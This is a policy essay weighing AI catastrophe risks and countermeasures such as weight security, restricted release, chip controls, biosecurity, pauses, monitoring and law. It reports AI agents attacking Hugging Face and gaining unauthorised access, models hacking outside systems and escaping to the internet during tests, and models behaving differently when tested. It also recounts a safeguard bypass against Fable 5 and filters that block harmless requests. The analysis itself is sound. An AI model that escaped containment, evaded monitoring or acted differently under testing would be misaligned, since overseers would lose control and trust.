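The third premise is about keeping options open, not irreversibility alone, since every death is irreversible, including the 1,000 certain ones in the example. A company that withholds a model's weights this year can publish them next year, but it can't get them back once they are published. That asymmetry is a reason to wait before publishing when nobody knows the probability of disaster.

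Waiting can also do permanent harm, for instance if patients die before a delayed model helps to find a treatment. Restrictions may last too, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear that they could permanently expand government power over what people may build, publish and research. Their examples are mixed. Courts and the executive eventually rolled back most limits on encryption, but terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped to expand FBI surveillance.

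The premise is strongest for open-weight releases and epidemics. It is weaker for an agent running on its developer's servers, where staff can switch it off, and for most cyberattacks, whose victims usually recover.

### How much warning there will be

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote in November that AI systems able to overthrow governments might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not. If they do arrive that soon, a government that waits for proof will be too late to replace vulnerable equipment or train more people to respond to attacks.

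Kapoor and Narayanan answer with their "continuity hypothesis". They point out that the public learned about the rogue agents of 2026 when the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. The public reacted fiercely even though the damage was fairly small, which suggests that societies may get useful warnings and respond to them.

This is encouraging evidence about rogue behaviour so far, but a warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI staff had seen the agents' message board weeks before the attack. The evidence is less reassuring about misuse, because a group planning an epidemic would have good reason to avoid a small, visible rehearsal.

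### Whether action helps, and at whose expense

Spending money on a smaller danger can save more lives than spending it on the largest one. Suppose one programme would cut the 0.5% chance of a million deaths by a tenth, saving an expected 500 lives a year. Another programme at the same price would prevent 800 of the 1,000 certain deaths, so it is the better purchase even though the danger it addresses is only a fifth as large.

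The Delphi panel thought mitigations would cut the probability of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by nearly half. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and they described the mitigations in one sentence, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies. The result shows that the experts thought the risk could be reduced, but a finance ministry could not use it to compare spending on mitigations with spending on another programme.

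The sixth premise attracts the angriest disagreement. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI in war while technology executives get very rich. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* also argues that a focus on extinction distracts from harms people can already observe. Those harms have identifiable victims, and it is much easier to check whether a remedy has worked. A legislature can pass only so many laws on AI in a year, so a law about hypothetical disasters may well displace one that would have helped people.

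Others put concentrated power first. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) worries about cheap AI hacking of fragile infrastructure and about a handful of companies using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. He therefore shares one half of the argument for putting these risks first, but regards the other half, the fear of rogue superintelligence, as part of the problem.

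The Delphi results support his concern about power almost as well as they support concern about weapons. The panel gave power centralisation a mean severity score of 3.47 out of 5, and weapons and cyberattacks 3.49. When everyone chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, and 23.5% included power centralisation, the second most common choice. Concentrated power also fits most of the six premises, since its effects could be extreme and an entrenched elite is hard to remove.

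Protecting against these risks first can reduce other harms or worsen them, depending on the measure. Fixing security flaws in a hospital's computers protects it from ordinary criminals as well as from a catastrophic attack. A licensing system that lets only three companies build powerful models might reduce misuse, but it would give those companies the power that Duncan fears.

### Extinction above everything else

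Some people think preventing human extinction should come before preventing even a disaster that kills a million people. Humanity would recover from losing a million people, but not from extinction. Many who hold this view also count all the people who would never be born. Sinha reports that Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%.

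Their case is strong even without counting future generations. With about eight billion people alive, a yearly extinction risk of one in eight million equals 1,000 expected deaths a year. The superforecasters were much less worried than the AI experts, but their median estimate still works out to roughly one in 20,000 a year, or about 400,000 expected deaths. Anyone who accepts that figure and the expected-loss method has to rank extinction far above most present harms.

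Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. If the stakes are large enough, almost any probability, however small, can dominate the calculation. The comparison is unfair to Hubinger, whose estimate is not tiny, but it applies to anyone who argues from the stakes alone. Such reasoning also fails to show what to do. If restricting AI development slightly raised the risk of extinction, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe it would, the same reasoning would be an equally strong argument against restrictions.

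More discussion may not lead the two sides to agree. Participants in the 2022 tournament spent months trying to persuade one another, with money offered for success, and few changed their minds.

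## Which protective measures each threat model supports

People who disagree about extinction risk can still agree on particular measures, because many threats depend on the same steps and a measure only has to block one of them. A hospital that patches its software quickly is harder to break into, whether the intruder is a ransomware gang or a runaway AI agent. Other measures help with only one danger. Withholding a model's weights, for example, does not stop an agent from misbehaving on its developer's own computers.

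Nonproliferation acts earliest, by limiting who obtains a dangerous capability. The measures developers apply to their own models come next and are the main protection against rogue behaviour. Resilience comes last and makes attacks and failures less damaging, whoever causes them.

### Limiting who obtains the capability

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) models AI nonproliferation on how governments restrict weapons of mass destruction. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, developers would protect their models' weights, and AI companies would detect and refuse malicious requests, much as DNA suppliers can refuse orders for known pathogens. These measures are aimed at terrorists and small pariah states. Among great powers, the strategy relies on the threat of sabotage.

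The case depends on all states, even rivals, wanting to keep these capabilities from terrorists. They plausibly do, but this shared interest has so far not stopped Chinese companies from publishing most of the strongest open-weight models.

Securing model weights blocks theft and makes it harder for a model to escape, so it helps against both misuse and rogue replication. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well it works, since companies publish little about attempted thefts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI, which is a bad sign. Strict security slows researchers down, and it achieves much less once an equivalent model is free to download.

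Restricted release keeps attackers from using a model that already exists. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters that pass certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model (Fortune, 2026).

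This arrangement gave defenders about five months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public. It protects much less against rogue behaviour, because Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while a trusted government institute was using the model. It also burdens ordinary customers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a wider margin than in any earlier release. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

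### The June 2026 order

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

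The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the order most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip exports to particular Chinese customers, but had never used the power so broadly.

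Anthropic says the cause was a report from Amazon researchers. They had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to demonstrate how a flaw could be exploited. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and says all of them could produce the same demonstration. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government may have known something it did not disclose.

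Commerce allowed some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on June 26. On June 30 it dropped the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments. The company says it will give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, warn officials quickly about serious weaknesses, and supply computing power for government research. It also trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

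The episode showed that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn within hours, which nobody can do with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the order was based on nationality, which is a poor indicator of how dangerous a user is. As written, it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a Canadian power company.

### Chip controls

Advanced chips are needed both to train a frontier model and to run many copies of it. Controls on chips are therefore relevant both to proliferation and to any swarm of agents that must find computing power to survive. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium and want governments to monitor shipments, keep inventories and use chips that can report their location. The comparison is imperfect because anyone who downloads a trained model benefits from the chips used to train it without having to obtain them.

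Until recently, Chinese developers could use overseas data centres to rent chips they were not allowed to import. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That would give defenders longer to prepare, but the forecast is anonymous and Moonshot has strong reason to complain about the restrictions.

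In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits existing chip export controls with much of America's lead in AI and wants Congress to tighten them. The controls cost chipmakers sales and restrict ordinary Chinese firms as well as those that worry the US government. They cannot take back a model once it is published, and they become less effective as training gets cheaper.

### Making society harder to damage

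Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience because nonproliferation can fail completely once a single capable model gets out. Preventing that would require ever tighter worldwide control and leave everyone dependent on a few companies. Better defences are mostly worth funding even if the forecasts of catastrophe are wrong, because they also protect against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics.

For biological weapons, researchers have done more to measure the danger than to reduce it. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, found practical steps "underdeveloped" compared with work on evaluating models. They sorted the available proposals by the stage of an attack each would interrupt.

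DNA-synthesis screening can stop an attacker from obtaining materials. If a supplier refuses the order, better advice is no help, whether it came from a closed model, an open one or a textbook. Screening costs suppliers money and slows legitimate laboratories, and its value depends on nearly every supplier taking part and knowing what to look for. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences will not be enough once novel organisms become easy to design. It judges this to be well beyond today's most advanced AI, but says it may be closer than it seems.

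Disease surveillance gives health services more time to respond to an attack, though it cannot prevent one. If infections double every three days, detecting the outbreak 12 days sooner leaves health services with one-sixteenth as many cases at the start of their response. Unlike Bostrom's panopticon, an early-warning system monitors for pathogens rather than for people planning attacks, and it is just as useful in a natural epidemic. It needs continuous funding, including in years without an outbreak.

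RAND's roadmap of August 2026 combines measures like these. According to Axios, its nine strategies would limit access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter people from trying. Its proposal to restrict access to some of the open biological data and tools that medical research now relies on may be the hardest to accept. Steph Guerra, the lead author, wants tiers of access that would let legitimate scientists keep using the most easily misused data. Even so, restrictions could slow research, including research on treatments.

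The roadmap also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent. Someone who wants to start an epidemic has less reason to try if vaccines and hospitals would quickly contain it. Deterrence works only on attackers who care whether they succeed, and it does not prevent accidents.

Guerra calls for layers of protection that reinforce one another. If three independent measures each stop 70% of attempts, only 2.7% get past all three. But if all three depend on the same thing, such as a developer recognising a dangerous request, one mistake can defeat them all, and as many as 30% of attempts can get through. In *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues describe a RAND workshop whose participants looked for such dependencies and for ways each measure could fail.

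For cyberattacks, resilience mostly means repairing software before attackers exploit it. The two months of preparation before the PHP disclosure are the best recent evidence that this can work on a large scale. But automatic patching everywhere would make the next faulty update more damaging than CrowdStrike's, which reached millions of machines before the company withdrew it.

Cryptography takes longer to replace than a faulty program. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch to post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027. Martin cites reports that the US National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb research on breaking encryption, which Anthropic then blocked for all its customers. Nonproliferation and resilience work together here, because restricting methods of breaking encryption gives everyone time to install its replacement. The block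 also stops well-meaning cryptographers from using Claude to find other weaknesses.

### When there is no time to adapt

A company can install a software patch overnight, but a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and delivered while the disease is spreading. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a commentary on RAND research, reports the research's conclusion that biology currently favours the attacker. Defenders lead only in access to money, laboratories and open science, and that lead may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper. Amodei also expects severe biological risks to be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have the advantage and the worst biological outcome is more severe.

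Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center describe biological risks as increasingly a hybrid of nuclear and cyber risks. That seems right, and it is a reason both to restrict models and to build defences. If one pathogen release could start a catastrophic epidemic, a defence that arrives a year late is nearly worthless, so it makes sense to hold back the model first and use the delay to build the defence. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for building defences over restricting models is much easier to accept for cyberattacks, because victims usually recover and defenders need the best tools themselves.

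Resilience measures such as backup generators and manual controls would limit the harm from a rogue AI agent that disabled a hospital, but they would do little against rogue systems that already held power over the institutions in charge of the response.

### What developers do with their own models

Testing before release can expose dangerous abilities while the developer can still withhold the model. It is less reliable for exposing unsafe tendencies, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Tests have also become a source of danger. Meta disclosed in August 2026 that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company's misconfiguration gave the model internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Outside testers provide a check on the developer,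 but each one is another place where such a mistake can happen. The basic protection against these accidents is containment, which means keeping a model under test from affecting anything outside its test environment.

Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risks of an activity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

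Writing down why a training run should be safe gives critics specific claims to challenge, but it will not achieve much if the company that wants the run is the only judge of the argument.

Incident reporting cannot prevent the first incident, but it lets victims repair the damage and other developers look for the same fault. Anthropic found its own cases only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. A company that reports promptly risks lawsuits and embarrassment, and a careless report can draw attackers to an unrepaired flaw.

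### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on August 18 that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It did so because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's framework. During the pause, staff strengthened the isolation of research systems and extended monitoring. After the two weeks, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about how the models behaved.

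The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, which is a large amount at this scale. When it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the summer, days passed between the first security alert and the overload that interrupted the ExploitGym tests.

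OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. It resumed on October 1. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The September breach shows that the August work left gaps. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. So the pauses did not make OpenAI secure, though they gave staff time to find and fix problems they might otherwise have left until later. A pause at one company also does not change published models or stop its rivals from working.

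### Mandatory testing and a slower frontier

Amodei used to argue that transparency laws were enough, because an early law with detailed requirements might miss the real dangers and create useless paperwork. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified outside body would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Companies would also have to protect their weights and report serious incidents promptly.

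Anthropic was soon subject to such a power. It complied with the June order but objected that a recall should come from a transparent process set out in statute, and that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases. The two positions are consistent, but any law of this kind needs somebody to decide which weaknesses are narrow. Anthropic has started drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rates a weakness by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The first criterion measures marginal risk, so a weakness would score lower every time a rival released a stronger model.

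In September, Amodei proposed slowing down the improvement of the models themselves, in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and training and report incidents. Banks in some countries already work alongside embedded supervisors. Anthropic has committed to this step on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law restricts agreements between competitors.
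3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argues that an extra year or two of work on today's models, however, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

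A slowdown helps most against rogue AI, because the research it allows time for is mainly about understanding and controlling models. Its effect on proliferation depends on who else slows down. If the followers are six months behind and the leaders halve their pace for a year, followers who keep up their full pace will catch up by the end of that year. Followers would probably slow down too if they depend on distilling the leaders' models, and chip controls might hold them back further. But tightening chip controls against China makes it harder to negotiate the third step with the Chinese government.

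Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of hype and "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford tests that a smaller rival cannot and plans to spend substantial money supporting its proposals. Amodei also presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and an agreement among leading companies to slow down together could work rather like a cartel.

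Some evidence suggests otherwise. A computing-power threshold would exempt most small developers, and embedded evaluators will expose Anthropic's failures first. His motives have little bearing on whether outside testing works, but they are a good reason to keep AI companies from choosing the testers or setting the pass mark.

### What the law requires now

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident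 only if it results in death or injury, so the state may never learn of a theft, even though that is the event that matters most for proliferation.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Amodei also lists an Illinois law, SB 315, among the transparency measures that Anthropic helped pass. None of these laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

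The EU's AI Act is stricter. It requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to test and secure those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is the closest power in force to the one Amodei wants, but it does not depend on an outside body testing the model before release.

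OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both California's and the EU's requirements. Its processes apply to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. The provision for internal models matters a good deal because OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

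US federal policy has come mainly from the executive branch. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and encouraged closer cooperation on testing, but Anthropic describes the standard now under discussion as voluntary. Lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, and in early December Congress was weighing stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill. Just Security warned in June that unless the government considers broader safety rules, its only option may be to issue more private, one-off orders like the one to Anthropic.

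### Choosing between measures

Legislators who cannot decide which danger is greater can start with measures that help under several threat models and leave later choices open, such as securing model weights and reporting incidents promptly. Restricting a model is harder to decide on because it keeps the model from criminals but also from some of the people who would use it to fix their own systems. The right choice depends on whether biological or cyber misuse is the greater worry.

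An asterisk in the table marks a measure that helps at least somewhat against all three dangers. The ratings are rough judgements, since hardly anyone has tested these measures against a real attempt at mass harm.

| Measure | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Rogue AI | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights* | Some | Some | Some | Slows research, including safety research |
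| Restricted release | Strong until an open model catches up | Strong until an open model catches up | Little | Shuts out some defenders and scientists |
| Chip controls* | Some | Some | Some | Makes agreement with China harder |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Strong | None | Only if the system needs DNA | Delays legitimate laboratories |
| Disease surveillance | Strong | None | Only in an epidemic | Competes with other health spending |
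| Faster software repair and new cryptography | Little | Strong | Some | A faulty update can reach everyone at once |
| Outside testing before release* | Some | Some | Some | More places where a test can go wrong |
| Safety cases for training | Little | Little | Some | Slows training while rivals continue |
| Incident reporting* | Some | Some | Some | May reveal flaws before anyone repairs them |
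| A pause at one developer | Little | Little | Some | Rivals catch up |
| A coordinated slowdown* | Some | Some | Strong | Delays benefits and may protect the leading companies |
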